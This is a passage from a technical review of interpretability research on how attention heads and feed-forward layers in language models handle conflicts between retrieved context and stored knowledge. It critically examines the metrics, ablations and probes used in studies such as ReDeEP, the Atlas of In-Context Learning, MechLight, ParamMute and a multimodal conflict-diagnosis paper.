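This formula does not include the head's output, so a head affects its own score only by determining which passage tokens enter the average. The copying and suppressing toy heads from the first section attend to the same tokens, so they would get the same external context score if the final vectors were the same, even though one raises the score of "Rome" and the other lowers it.

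The parametric knowledge score measures how much a feed-forward layer changes the model's prediction. It applies the logit lens just before and just after the layer, turns both sets of scores into probability distributions $q$, and computes the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) between them, which is zero when the distributions are identical:

$$P_n^{l} = \mathrm{JSD}\left(q(x_n^{\text{mid}}),\; q(x_n^{\text{next}})\right).$$

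This measure is symmetric. If a layer changes the probabilities of "Rome" and "Paris" from 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.3 and 0.7, the divergence is 0.12 bits, and the reverse change gives the same value. The score therefore shows how much a layer changed the probabilities, but not whether the change favoured the memory answer.

The names of the scores assume that attention heads supply the context and feed-forward layers supply stored facts. Sun, Zang and colleagues call both scores proxies that may not be exact. The capital-city experiments give a specific reason for caution, since GPT-2 XL retrieved "Paris" partly through attention to the word "France".

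### How the scores relate to hallucination

In Llama2-7B-chat, 1,006 of the 1,024 heads had a higher external context score on truthful responses than on hallucinated ones. For most heads, responses with higher scores were also less likely to be hallucinated.

This near-uniformity is weaker evidence about individual heads than it seems, because all the heads' scores at a token share the same final vector $x_n^L$. If the final vectors of hallucinated text are generally less similar to those of the passage, nearly every head's score falls, even for heads that play no part in the error.

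The researchers then tested whether the heads most closely linked to hallucination are ones that copy. They computed a copying score for each of the 1,024 heads from its weights. Across heads, this score had a correlation of 0.41 with the gap between a head's scores on truthful and hallucinated responses, and 0.46 with the strength of the head's link to truthfulness. These correlations describe which heads have the strongest association, but they don't measure how well a head's activity predicts a hallucination.

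The copying score could also rank a strong copy-suppressing head as a copying head. It uses the trace of a matrix that shows how attending to each token affects that token's own score. A positive trace suggests copying and a negative one suggests suppression, but the paper's appendix describes ranking heads by the trace's absolute value.

The feed-forward layers showed the opposite pattern from the heads. In the later layers, the parametric knowledge score was higher for hallucinated responses. The researchers call the layers whose scores correlate most strongly with hallucination Knowledge FFNs, and conclude that these layers add too much stored knowledge. However, a layer could also change the prediction a lot because it is responding to what the heads have just brought from the passage.

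### Did the passages contradict stored knowledge?

For most of the RAGTruth responses, nobody tested what the model had stored. Sun, Zang and colleagues ran the model without the passage only for prompts where its original response had been truthful. They then used GPT-4o to select the cases where the two responses agreed. In these cases the model's stored knowledge matched the passage, so there was no conflict.

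These cases had higher external context scores and lower parametric knowledge scores than hallucinated responses. This again compares truthful with hallucinated responses, and it doesn't isolate the effect of knowing the answer. The paper labels the hallucinated responses as cases where the model doesn't know the answer. If this is right, many of them resemble the second museum case, where the model has stored no date and invents one. An invented date may still come from general associations in the weights, but it doesn't show that a stored answer overrode the passage.

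ReDeEP's results are therefore evidence about unsupported output. Some of the hallucinations probably arose from knowledge conflicts, but the labels don't show which.

### Disturbing the copying heads and feed-forward layers

To test for a causal effect, the researchers replaced the attention scores of the 32 strongest copying heads with random numbers before the softmax, so that each head drew on arbitrary tokens. As a control, they did the same to the nearest other heads in the same layers. Separately, they multiplied the output of five Knowledge FFNs by ten and compared this with amplifying neighbouring feed-forward layers.

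Disturbing the copying heads increased the model's loss on the truthful responses more than disturbing the control heads did, and amplifying the Knowledge FFNs increased it more than amplifying neighbouring FFNs did.

The matched controls make this stronger evidence than the correlations, but the experiment measured the probability of a truthful response rather than the frequency of hallucinations. A truthful summary repeats names and figures from the passage, so impairing copying would lower its probability whatever the model wrote instead. The experiment therefore shows that these components support accurate use of the passage, but not that they failed in the responses annotators marked.

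Another experiment examined hallucinated statements from Llama2-7B-chat. The researchers split the passage into chunks and found the chunk that received the most attention while the model wrote each statement. In 77.5 percent of cases, GPT-4o judged that this chunk could reveal the conflict between the response and the passage. The researchers conclude that the model had usually attended to the right information and lost it later. They suggest copy suppression as a possible cause but did not test it. The experiment also has no baseline for how often GPT-4o would judge the same of a randomly chosen chunk.

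This finding complicates the usual summary of the paper. For example, *SEReDeEP* (2025), a detection method that builds on both scores, attributes hallucinations to copying heads that use too little of the passage and feed-forward layers that rely too much on stored knowledge. If the heads mostly attended to the right place, attention alone would not have revealed the errors.

### Detection accuracy and the correction method

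ReDeEP combines the two scores into a single hallucination score for each token:

$$H_n = \alpha \sum_{l \in \mathcal{F}} P_n^{l} \;-\; \beta \sum_{(l,h) \in \mathcal{A}} E_n^{l,h}.$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ is a set of feed-forward layers, $\mathcal{A}$ is a set of copying heads, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive weights. A second version works on chunks of text instead of tokens. It uses attention to pair chunks of the response with chunks of the passage, then measures the similarity of each pair with a separate embedding model, which turns text into vectors.

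The researchers tested both versions on RAGTruth and on Dolly (AC), a smaller dataset with accurate passages. They report the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated response scores higher than a randomly chosen truthful one. Random scoring would give an AUC of 0.5. The table compares ReDeEP with the best of the other methods tested on each model and dataset.

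| Model | RAGTruth, best other method | RAGTruth, ReDeEP by token / by chunk | Dolly, best other method | Dolly, ReDeEP by token / by chunk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 0.729 | 0.733 / 0.746 | 0.711 | 0.688 / 0.795 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 0.809 | 0.818 / 0.824 | 0.721 | 0.723 / 0.842 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 0.709 | 0.752 / 0.729 | 0.704 | 0.670 / 0.735 |

The token version, which uses only the model's own activations, was slightly ahead on RAGTruth for the LLaMA2 models but fell behind another method twice on Dolly. The largest gains came from the chunk version on Dolly. Its accuracy there partly depends on a separate embedding model, so it doesn't measure how informative the heads are by themselves.

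On RAGTruth, the external context score alone was nearly as good as the full token version, with AUCs of 0.723, 0.804 and 0.734 for the three models. The parametric knowledge score alone reached 0.695, 0.721 and 0.610. The best number of components varied a lot. For LLaMA3-8B on RAGTruth, the token version used three heads and 30 of the 32 feed-forward layers. This hardly fits the idea that a few late layers inject stored facts.

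The researchers also built a correction method, AARF (Add Attention Reduce FFN). When a token's hallucination score exceeds a threshold, AARF amplifies the copying heads and weakens the Knowledge FFNs. On RAGTruth it multiplied the heads' outputs by 5 and the FFNs' outputs by 0.2, and on Dolly it used factors of 2 and 0.5. GPT-4o compared the responses in pairs and judged those with AARF more truthful overall. Because AARF changes both the heads and the FFNs at once, the result doesn't show how much the heads contributed.

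### Sorting heads by relevance

*The Atlas of In-Context Learning* (Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues, 2025) studied the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Its main experiments used NQ-Swap, whose passages are real text with a substituted answer. It used passages from an actual retriever only in supplementary tests.

Their method, AttnLRP, is a form of relevance propagation. It starts with the score of one answer token and works backwards through the model, dividing that score among each layer's inputs according to how much they contributed. For example, if a score of 4 is the sum of 5 from one input and −1 from another, those inputs receive relevances of 5 and −1. Unlike direct logit attribution, the method also credits a head for its effects through later layers. However, it explains one run of the model and doesn't test what would have happened without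 the head.

For each head, the researchers added up the positive relevance of its output over all tokens $i$ and dimensions $k$:

$$R_h(y) = \sum_i \sum_k \max\left(0,\; R(z_{i,k}^h \mid y)\right).$$

Here $z^h$ is the head's result before the final matrix $W_O$. They then compared two situations. With an altered passage in the prompt, they explained the context answer $a_c$. With no passage, they explained the correct answer $a_m$, using only questions that the model answered correctly. The difference is

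$$D_h = \mathbb{E}_{\text{passage}}\left[R_h(a_c)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{no passage}}\left[R_h(a_m)\right].$$

The 100 heads with the highest $D_h$ are the in-context heads, and the 100 with the lowest are the parametric heads. They correspond roughly to the context heads and memory heads of earlier studies, but those studies compared support for two answers to the same prompt, whereas $D_h$ compares support for the chosen answer in two different prompts. A head can therefore count as parametric because it supports the chosen answer more when there is no passage, even if it never works against the passage's answer.

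Removing negative relevance before summing also hides suppression. A head with relevances of 3 and −5 in two dimensions lowers the answer's score overall, but its own score is still 3. Kahardipraja and colleagues chose to focus on heads that raise an answer's score and mention that some heads have an inhibitory effect.

### What removing these heads did

Setting the outputs of the selected heads to zero reduced recall, the share of the correct answer's words that appear in the response. The researchers removed in-context heads when there was a passage and parametric heads when there was none. In Llama 3.1, removing 20 heads cut recall by 14 to 64 percent across the tests, and removing 100 cut it by 44 to 69 percent. Removing random heads made almost no difference. The researchers selected the heads using only NQ-Swap, but removing them also reduced recall on TriviaQA, another set of questions.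 Removing 20 in-context heads reduced recall about as much as removing 100 heads that an earlier method had selected by attention weight.

The NQ-Swap test is more relevant to knowledge conflict because it measures which answer the model outputs instead when heads are removed. The researchers removed in-context heads and measured recall of the original answer, then removed parametric heads and measured recall of the substituted one.

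| Model | Heads removed | Answer measured | None | 20 | 60 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | In-context | Original | 9.5 | 24.1 | 35.1 | 16.9 |
| Mistral | In-context | Original | 12.0 | 35.6 | 37.6 | 45.9 |
| Gemma 2 | In-context | Original | 13.3 | 27.7 | 20.3 | 9.2 |
| Llama 3.1 | Parametric | Substituted | 68.7 | 72.5 | 74.2 | 76.4 |
| Mistral | Parametric | Substituted | 67.6 | 72.9 | 75.3 | 62.0 |
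| Gemma 2 | Parametric | Substituted | 66.6 | 69.3 | 73.5 | 73.9 |

Without any passage, recall of the original answer was 51.6 percent for Llama 3.1, 46.3 for Mistral and 44.6 for Gemma 2. With the misleading passage present and 100 in-context heads removed, Mistral came very close to its no-passage level. Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 recovered part of the way, then got worse as more heads were removed, much as Gemma did in the head-removal tests by Li and colleagues.

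Removing parametric heads had a smaller effect, at most about 8 percentage points, as one would expect if stored answers caused only a minority of the failures to follow the passage. One altered passage names Carrie Underwood as the successor of Louis XIII who expanded Versailles. Llama 3.1 first answered "Louis XIII", which matches neither the passage nor the model's stored answer. With in-context heads removed, it answered "Louis XIV".

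These experiments also give limited evidence about conflict, because the models could produce the original answer without a passage only about half the time. The researchers describe filtering for stored answers when they identified parametric heads from prompts without a passage, but not when they ran the ablations on altered passages. The altered passages always contradict the original answer. Many therefore conflict with the model's stored knowledge, but others may contradict nothing it had stored.

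When the researchers gave the models the top passage from a real retriever on TriviaQA, all three had lower recall than with no passage. Llama 3.1's recall fell from 74.4 to 66.1 percent. A retrieved passage may lack the answer, in which case it competes with stored knowledge without contradicting it.

### Reading the question and retrieving the answer

Removing in-context heads also reduced recall when there was no passage. Kahardipraja and colleagues explain this by dividing the heads' work into two jobs. If a passage describes Mike Tyson as a firefighter and the question is "What has Mike Tyson worked as?", the model has to work out that the question asks for an occupation, and then find "firefighter" in the passage. Without a passage, the model still has to work out what the question asks for.

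The researchers separated the heads' roles by propagating relevance to the attention weights and adding up the relevance assigned to each source token. They classified heads with the most relevance on the question's tokens as task heads, and those with the most on the answer in the passage as retrieval heads. Task relevance peaked in the middle layers, and retrieval relevance peaked in later layers. Jin and colleagues found a similar order in GPT-2 XL, where information about the question reached the answer position before the candidate answers did.

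The two groups do not fit perfectly within one category, since some task heads in Gemma 2 score as parametric. The task heads for answering questions also failed to induce translation, so the researchers had to find another set of 15 heads for that task.

### Moving head outputs and redirecting attention

Three further experiments used short biographies of 4,255 notable people to test what the groups do. Two of them used function vectors. Here, a function vector is a head's output from the end of one prompt, multiplied by a constant and inserted into the same head during another prompt.

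To test task heads, the researchers ran the model on a biography followed by a question such as "At which institution was he educated?" They then inserted the heads' outputs while the model processed someone else's biography with no question. Given a biography of Tim Berners-Lee, Llama 3.1 produced "The Queen's College", where Berners-Lee studied, so the inserted outputs had carried over the question but not the first person's answer.

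The researchers tested parametric heads without a biography. In one example, they took these heads' outputs at the end of "John Backus was born in" and inserted them into a question about Helena Bonham Carter's occupation. The model answered "computer scientist", which is Backus's occupation.

To test retrieval heads, the researchers inserted the title of a famous poem into a biography. They forced the heads to attend to the title by adding 5 to each of its attention scores and multiplying the result by 1,000 before the softmax. The models then reproduced titles such as "The Road Not Taken". The table gives recall of the intended output, first with random heads and then with the selected ones.

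| Intervention | Llama 3.1 | Mistral | Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert outputs of task heads | 18.0 → 94.8 | 9.5 → 88.5 | 7.5 → 88.0 |
| Insert outputs of parametric heads | 6.7 → 38.8 | 13.0 → 44.0 | 6.8 → 34.8 |
| Redirect attention of retrieval heads | 15.9 → 93.5 | 8.6 → 97.0 | 3.9 → 87.4 |

These interventions show that the selected heads can have the effects their names suggest, but not that the heads store the facts. The Backus vector came from a sentence about his birthplace but led the model to give his occupation, so it may mainly have identified the person and left later layers to supply the occupation. The researchers allow for this, suggesting that parametric heads carry information about the subject that may or may not include the answer.

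The researchers imposed the attention themselves in the retrieval experiment, as with the boosted copy-suppressing heads, so the experiment doesn't show whether these heads would attend to the same word on their own when the context contradicts the model's stored knowledge.

### Tracing an answer to its source

Kahardipraja and colleagues then used the retrieval heads to trace whether an answer came from the context or from the model's stored knowledge. At the answer position, they measured how strongly each head's output promoted a given token and combined these values in a linear probe that classified the token as contextual or parametric. The probe reached an AUC of 0.95 for Llama 3.1, 0.98 for Mistral and 0.94 for Gemma 2.

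The researchers located the source within the passage by combining the heads' attention weights, giving more influence to heads that promoted the answer and were useful to the probe. The token with the highest total was the correct source 97 percent of the time in Llama 3.1, 96 percent in Mistral and 84 percent in Gemma 2. Relevance propagation reached 98, 99 and 96 percent but needs an extra backward pass.

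This experiment is more likely to involve conflict than the ablations are, because the researchers kept only prompts where both the substituted answer and the correct stored answer were among the model's ten most likely tokens. The model would not necessarily give an answer ranked tenth, but it does assign that answer some probability.

According to the researchers, the same design allows contextual and parametric activations to be compared on identical inputs. It also makes the classification easier than it sounds, because the contextual token is a word in the passage and the parametric token usually is not. Heads that copy words from the passage will therefore tend to promote the contextual token, whatever the model's final answer. The probe is good evidence that these heads distinguish a copied candidate from a stored one, but weaker evidence that they show which source determined the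 answer. The test also leaves out cases where the passage and the model's memory agree.

### Highlighting the passage with one head

Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025) made head attribution visible to users in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*. Their method, MechLight, picks one head and highlights the words it attends to. Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), reprints the study.

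MechLight scores each head by the difference between its direct logit attributions for the two candidate answers, as Yu and colleagues did in Pythia. It then selects the head that most favours the answer the model gave and uses that head's attention weights at the answer position as the highlights.

The researchers tested this on GPT-2 XL, two Pythia models and two Qwen2.5 models, with up to 7 billion parameters. The texts came from four datasets, ranging from short statements about capitals to passages of around 700 tokens. They imitate several things a retriever might return, though none were retrieved by search.

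The researchers made the conflict explicit by first asking each model the question with no context, then keeping only items where the passage contradicted its answer. Such a contradiction exists even when the stored answer is wrong. In one setup, however, the passage is about a different subject, such as a wrestling company with headquarters in Chile when the question is about a Welsh football club. The passage contains a wrong answer that the model might give, but it makes no claim about the club, so it doesn't contradict what the model has stored.

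### How well the highlights matched the source used

Useful highlights should differ depending on whether the model used the passage or its memory. The researchers measured how much the five highest highlight scores reduced uncertainty about which source the model had used. With one conflicting passage, MechLight reduced it by about 16.5 percent. Feature ablation, which blanks out one word at a time and measures the change in the answer's score, reduced it by 19.8 percent but varied more between models and datasets. With two passages, where the task was to tell which one the model had used, MechLight reduced uncertainty by 24.9 percent and feature ablation by 17.9 percent.

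Most of the uncertainty remained, even though MechLight had the advantage of selecting the head after the answer's source was known. A head chosen because it favours the context answer is likely to attend to the context, so the method itself creates some difference between the two groups.

The highlights were better at pointing to the answer word when the model had used the passage. With one conflicting passage, their median reciprocal rank was 0.345, or about third place. A simpler method that highlights the attention of one head in the last layer averaged only 0.147. Both methods display attention weights, so how the head is chosen evidently matters.

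In one obvious failure, the model was given the statement that the capital of Afghanistan is Valletta and answered "Valletta", but none of the five highlighted tokens was that word. In about a third of a sample of such failures on short texts, most of the highlights were on punctuation, function words or stock openings.

Sun, Atanasova and colleagues warn that attention weights are "not a causal guarantee of information flow", which is part of a wider debate over whether attention explains model behaviour. They add that later layers can cancel the chosen head's contribution, and that one head may give a less complete picture in larger models. The Atlas study combined 30 or 40 heads and reported higher localisation figures. Those figures are consistent with the concern about relying on one head, but the studies' models, texts and selection of cases differ too much for a direct comparison.

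The clearest mismatch came from long texts with two passages. When the model took its answer from the second passage, the attention-based highlights tended to favour the first. Feature ablation and a gradient-based method tended to favour the second passage when the answer came from the first. Both tendencies remained after the researchers swapped the passages, so position influenced the highlights regardless of what the passages said.

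## Comparing head activity at conflict and non-conflict tokens

Often only a few claims in a long response conflict with the prompt or with the model's stored knowledge. Researchers can mark those claims and compare attention head activity there with activity in the rest of the text. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning* by counting the heads whose output vector is longer than a threshold. They credit the idea to a study of feed-forward layers.

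### Active neurons in feed-forward layers

A feed-forward layer contains thousands of neurons. Each neuron $j$ has a key $k_j$, which it compares with the incoming vector $x$, and a value $v_j$, which it adds to the layer's output in proportion to the result:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j v_j, \qquad a_j = \sigma(x \cdot k_j).$$

Here $m$ is the number of neurons and $\sigma$ is a fixed function. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ParamMute*, count a neuron as active when $a_j$ is above zero. A layer's activation ratio $R^l$ is the share of its neurons that are active, averaged over the tokens of a response. The activation gap is the difference between unfaithful and faithful responses:

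$$\Delta R^l = \mathbb{E}_{\text{unfaithful}}\left[R^l\right] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{faithful}}\left[R^l\right].$$

To label the responses, the researchers asked LLaMA3-8B-Instruct each question five times without a passage and kept those where the same answer came up at least three times. GPT-4o and GLM-4-plus then compared that answer with an accurate passage. The answer counted as unfaithful if both models found a conflict. Human annotators agreed with these judgements about 90 percent of the time.

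This procedure shows what the model has stored, which the hallucination labels in RAGTruth do not. But it uses "unfaithful" in an unusual way, to describe an answer the model gave from memory rather than a response that ignored a passage. Since the passages are accurate, the gap is largely between wrong and right answers from memory, and the neurons may be responding to harder or more obscure questions.

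Most layers were about equally active for faithful and unfaithful answers, but a band of middle-to-deep layers was more active for unfaithful ones. The two groups came from different mixtures of datasets. For example, SearchQA supplied 44 percent of the faithful answers but about a fifth of the unfaithful ones. The mixture can't fully explain the pattern, because the pattern persisted when Huang and colleagues examined single datasets. It also appeared in Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct and LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct.

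In the same band of layers, the activation ratio correlated positively with unfaithfulness, with p-values below 0.05. The dataset has more than 30,000 answers, so even a correlation of about 0.01 would meet that threshold.

### Switching off the selected layers

To test for a causal effect, Huang and colleagues multiplied the activations in the selected layers by a factor $\lambda$ between 0 and 1.25. The lower the factor, the higher the model's loss on the unfaithful answers, meaning it assigned them lower probability. Raising the factor to 1.25 reduced the loss.

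Interpreting this requires the result for faithful answers, because damaging a model usually makes any answer less likely. The paper is inconsistent about that result. Suppression lowered the loss on faithful answers according to one paragraph, but raised it slightly according to another. The effect differs between the two groups either way, but only a lower loss on faithful answers would rule out some general damage.

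The researchers then switched off eight feed-forward layers completely and fine-tuned the model to use passages. They compared this with switching off other components. The table gives the average percentages of context and memory answers on questions where the stored answer contradicts the passage.

| Change to the model | Context answers | Memory answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.4 | 10.9 |
| Fine-tuning only | 69.5 | 7.0 |
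| Fine-tuning, selected feed-forward layers off | 69.5 | 6.2 |
| Fine-tuning, random feed-forward layers off | 67.7 | 7.2 |
| Fine-tuning, attention blocks of the selected layers off | 68.4 | 6.8 |

Switching off the selected layers reduced memory answers more than switching off random ones did, but only by about one percentage point. The activation gap had therefore identified layers that contribute to memory answers, though these layers do much more than supply stored facts. The fine-tuned model scored 9.9 percent on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with the layers off and 63.7 percent with them back on.

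The row for attention blocks doesn't show that heads matter less. Huang and colleagues chose the layers by their feed-forward activity, then removed every head in them, regardless of which answer each head supported. If a layer contains both memory heads and context heads, removing all of them could leave the balance between the two answers much the same.

### Objective and effective conflict

Tang and colleagues studied three models that take images as well as text and reason at length before answering. R1-Onevision-7B and Ocean-R1-7B-Instruct both have 28 layers and derive from the same model, Qwen2.5-VL. Llama-3.2V-11B-cot has 40 layers and derives from a different model.

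These models can draw on the image, the text of the prompt and their parametric knowledge, so three kinds of conflict are possible. A prior-text conflict ("prior" means parametric knowledge) is the context-memory conflict of the earlier experiments. In a vision-prior conflict, the image shows something that contradicts common sense, such as a boat sailing on desert sand. In a vision-text conflict, the image contradicts a false description in the prompt, which need not involve stored knowledge.

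The paper also separates a conflict in the input from a conflict in the model's reasoning. An objective conflict, $C^o(x) = 1$, exists when two sources disagree about a fact relevant to the input $x$, whatever the model then writes. An effective conflict, $C^e(t \mid x) = 1$, exists when the model relies on incompatible facts at step $t$ of its response. An objective conflict doesn't guarantee an effective one:

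$$P\left(C^e(t \mid x) = 1 \mid C^o(x) = 1\right) < 1.$$

One prompt contains the question of whether a heart attack is the same as a cardiac arrest, along with five false answers. The model first explains the two conditions correctly, then accepts the listed claim that both refer to inadequate blood flow to the heart. The objective conflict is present from the start, but the effective conflict appears only when the model turns to the false answers. Across all prompts, 78 to 90 percent of each model's responses contained at least one effective conflict.

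Separating conflict tokens from non-conflict tokens is useful for studying heads because a model may resolve a conflict within a few tokens, and the rest of its response may be about something else. The capital-city experiments instead gave each prompt a single label.

### How a token gets its conflict label

Tang and colleagues define effective conflict by what the model relies on, but label it using the model's responses. GPT-5 divided each response into short factual claims, called spans, and gave each span one of four labels.

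| Label | What GPT-5 looked for |
|---|---|
| Supported | The claim agrees with the image, the prompt and established facts |
| Vision-prior conflict | The claim contradicts the image because the model relied on prior knowledge |
| Prior-text conflict | The claim accepts something in the prompt that contradicts established facts |
| Vision-text conflict | The claim reflects a mismatch between the image and the prompt |

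Every token in a span received the span's label, and tokens outside all spans counted as non-conflict. The full set has about 155,000 spans from 7,522 responses.

Three annotators checked a tenth of the spans. They agreed with one another on the labels with a kappa of 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. This shows that people can apply the labels consistently, but it doesn't measure how often the annotators agreed with GPT-5.

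It also can't show whether a prior-text label marks a conflict with the model's own stored answer. The facts come from TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, and GPT-5 compared the model's claims with the dataset's correct answers. Nobody first asked the models these questions without the false answers in the prompt. The dataset targets mistakes that a model may have learned in training, so some of the labeled false claims may match what the model has stored, in which case the prompt and the weights agree.

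The conflict set also leaves out cases where a model rejects a false answer. The rejection is true, so GPT-5 should label it as supported. Its tokens then belong to the non-conflict set, even though the prompt contradicted the model's stored knowledge and the output could follow only one of them. For prior-text conflicts, the labels therefore separate tokens where the model accepts a falsehood from all other tokens.

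### Activation drift

Let $S_{\text{conf}}$ be the set of tokens with any conflict label and $S_{\text{non}}$ the set of all others. For a layer $l$ with $H$ heads, the head activation ratio on a set $S$ is

$$R^l(S) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,t) \in S}\; \frac{1}{H} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{1}\left[\,\lVert o_t^{l,h} \rVert > \gamma\,\right],$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the norm of the head's output exceeds the threshold $\gamma$ and 0 otherwise. Activation drift is the difference between the two ratios:

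$$\Delta R^l = R^l(S_{\text{conf}}) - R^l(S_{\text{non}}).$$

*ParamMute* counts a neuron as active when its activation is above zero, which is a fixed threshold. Heads have no comparable natural cut-off, because their attention weights always sum to 1 and they nearly always output something. Tang and colleagues set $\gamma$, the cut-off for heads, to the median norm over all responses, tokens, layers and heads in the training set. This was about 0.15 for the two 7B models and 0.12 for Llama-3.2V. Half of all head outputs are therefore "active" by construction, meaning only that their norm is above the median for that model.

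The paper describes $o$ as a vector with a single head's internal dimension, so $o$ appears to be the head's result before multiplication by $W_O$. If so, its norm would differ from the norm of the vector the head adds to the residual stream, because $W_O$ can stretch some directions and shrink others.

### Four heads and three kinds of change

This example uses invented norms for a layer with four heads to show what drift can and cannot detect. Each set contains one token to keep the averages simple, and the threshold is 0.15.

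| Case | Token | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 | Head 4 | Share active | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small change in one norm | Non-conflict | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.75 | |
| | Conflict | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.50 | −0.25 |
| Head 1 reverses direction | Non-conflict | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.75 | |
| | Conflict | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0 |
| All norms double | Non-conflict | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 1.00 | |
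| | Conflict | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.20 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0 |

In the small-change case, head 3 drops from just above the threshold to just below it. Its norm changes by only 0.02, but the drift is −0.25, the largest drift that one head out of four can produce.

The reversal affects the answer more. Suppose head 1 outputs (0.30, 0) at the non-conflict token and (−0.30, 0) at the conflict token, where the first number is the head's contribution to the score for "Rome". The contribution falls by 0.60, from raising the score to lowering it. The drift is still zero because the norm is 0.30 at both tokens.

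When all the norms double, every head adds twice as much as before, but the count of active heads stays at four because all four were already above the threshold. This can happen because one threshold applies to the whole model. If heads in a late layer generally have larger output norms than heads elsewhere, nearly all of them may exceed the median at every token, so drift can hardly register any change in that layer.

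Drift can also be zero because changes in individual heads cancel out. If one head rises above the threshold at conflict tokens and another falls below it, the layer's ratio stays the same. Even a large drift doesn't identify which heads changed, so it can't be used to label any of them as memory heads or context heads.

### Opposite signs in the two model families

In the two 7B models, drift was negative and strongest around layers 18 to 22, so fewer heads exceeded the threshold at conflict tokens than elsewhere. In Llama-3.2V, drift was positive in layers 30 to 39. Tang and colleagues call negative drift suppression and positive drift enhancement.

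These names can be misleading because a copy-suppressing head that becomes more active during a conflict would count towards enhancement, even though it lowers the copied answer's score.

The two 7B models share a base model, so their matching results are not independent. In effect, one model family has negative drift and the other has positive drift. Head norms differ between conflict and non-conflict tokens in both families, but the results don't support a general rule that conflict makes heads more or less active.

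### Reading conflict from the hidden state

Tang and colleagues also trained probes, small classifiers that predict a token's label from the model's internal vectors. An earlier probing study, *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering* (2024), used a simpler comparison between prompts whose context agrees with the stored answer and prompts whose context contradicts it, always at the last position before the answer. The residual stream carried a signal of conflict in the middle layers, but this signal weakened in later layers, especially in the outputs of the attention blocks and feed-forward layers. A companion study, *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* (2024), found no signal in the early layers.

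*That's Deprecated!* (2025) extended the approach from questions about capitals and Olympic winners to code generation. It also tested a non-linear probe, which worked best at different layers depending on model size.

Tang's linear probe takes the hidden state $h$, which is the residual stream after a chosen layer, and computes

$$P(z \mid h) = \mathrm{softmax}(W h + b),$$

where $z$ is either "no conflict" or one of the three conflict types. In the 7B models, the probes worked best in layers 15 to 22. In Llama-3.2V they still worked well at layer 39. The researchers noted that this is roughly where drift peaked, and they call these layers the conflict encoding stage. For the main tests they used layer 20 in the 7B models and layer 39 in Llama-3.2V.

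The table gives the AUC of the linear probe at those layers. The last column scores each claim by its highest-scoring token.

| Model | Distinction | All tokens | Tokens in claims only | Highest token in each claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Onevision | No conflict against any conflict | 0.817 | 0.768 | 0.932 |
| R1-Onevision | Prior-text conflict against the rest | 0.920 | 0.908 | 0.986 |
| Ocean-R1 | No conflict against any conflict | 0.830 | 0.785 | 0.950 |
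| Ocean-R1 | Prior-text conflict against the rest | 0.942 | 0.900 | 0.986 |
| Llama-3.2V | No conflict against any conflict | 0.887 | 0.796 | 0.939 |
| Llama-3.2V | Prior-text conflict against the rest | 0.969 | 0.902 | 0.984 |

The range of 93.2 to 98.8 percent in the paper's introduction covers claim-level scores like those in the last column. The table omits the 98.8 percent score, which is for vision-text conflicts in Ocean-R1. The probe is less reliable on individual tokens. In one breakdown, it missed 46.6 percent of all conflict tokens and 67.1 percent of those with a vision-prior label.

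The paper concludes that conflict is linearly separable, because a non-linear probe did about as well as a linear one. This holds for the claim-level scores, but for single tokens the non-linear probe was much better at distinguishing conflict from no conflict, which is the distinction drift depends on. In R1-Onevision, its AUC was 0.955, against 0.817 for the linear probe.

### Why the highest token raises the score

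For a claim with label $z$, the claim-level score is

$$P_{\text{span}} = \max_{t \in \text{span}} P(z \mid h_t).$$

A conflict claim now counts as detected if just one of its tokens has a clear signal, and the weak tokens around it no longer count as misses. In "no blue apples", the conflict might be obvious at "blue" and undetectable at "no". Tang and colleagues take the improvement as evidence that the signal is concentrated at pivotal tokens like "blue".

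The maximum can raise accuracy even when no token is pivotal. Suppose that each token has a 50 percent chance of exceeding some cut-off in a conflict claim and a 2 percent chance in a supported claim. If claims have five independent tokens, the probe has five chances to detect each conflict, and at least one token exceeds the cut-off in 97 percent of conflict claims and 10 percent of supported ones. Neighbouring tokens are not independent in practice, so the real gain would be smaller.

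The calculation also assumes the boundaries of each claim are known. GPT-5 identified them after the response was complete. A detector running while the model writes would not have them, so its accuracy would be closer to the token-level figures.

### How the two sets of tokens differ

The tokens in the two sets differ in ways other than conflict, so drift may not reflect conflict alone. GPT-5 was told to extract the shortest span that expresses a claim, leaving out articles and surrounding words. Most function words therefore end up in the non-conflict set, along with headings, stock phrases and supported claims.

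On the published averages, R1-Onevision's responses contain about 17 claims each. About six have a conflict label, and these cover 4 percent of the tokens. If supported claims are about as long, they cover another 8 percent or so, and the remaining 88 percent of the text lies outside any claim. Drift in this model would then mostly compare false or disputed claims with text that contains no claims.

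Such a comparison could show drift even without any conflict, since the norm of a head's output depends on the kind of word it processes. The probe results suggest that this matters, because restricting the test to tokens inside claims lowered the AUC for detecting conflict in all three models. For prior-text conflicts in Llama-3.2V, the drop was larger at a false alarm rate of 10 percent, where the share of conflict tokens detected fell from 94.4 to 66.0 percent. The probe had evidently learned in part to tell claims from other text. Tang and colleagues define drift over all tokens, but comparing conflict claims with similar supported claims would be a fairer test.

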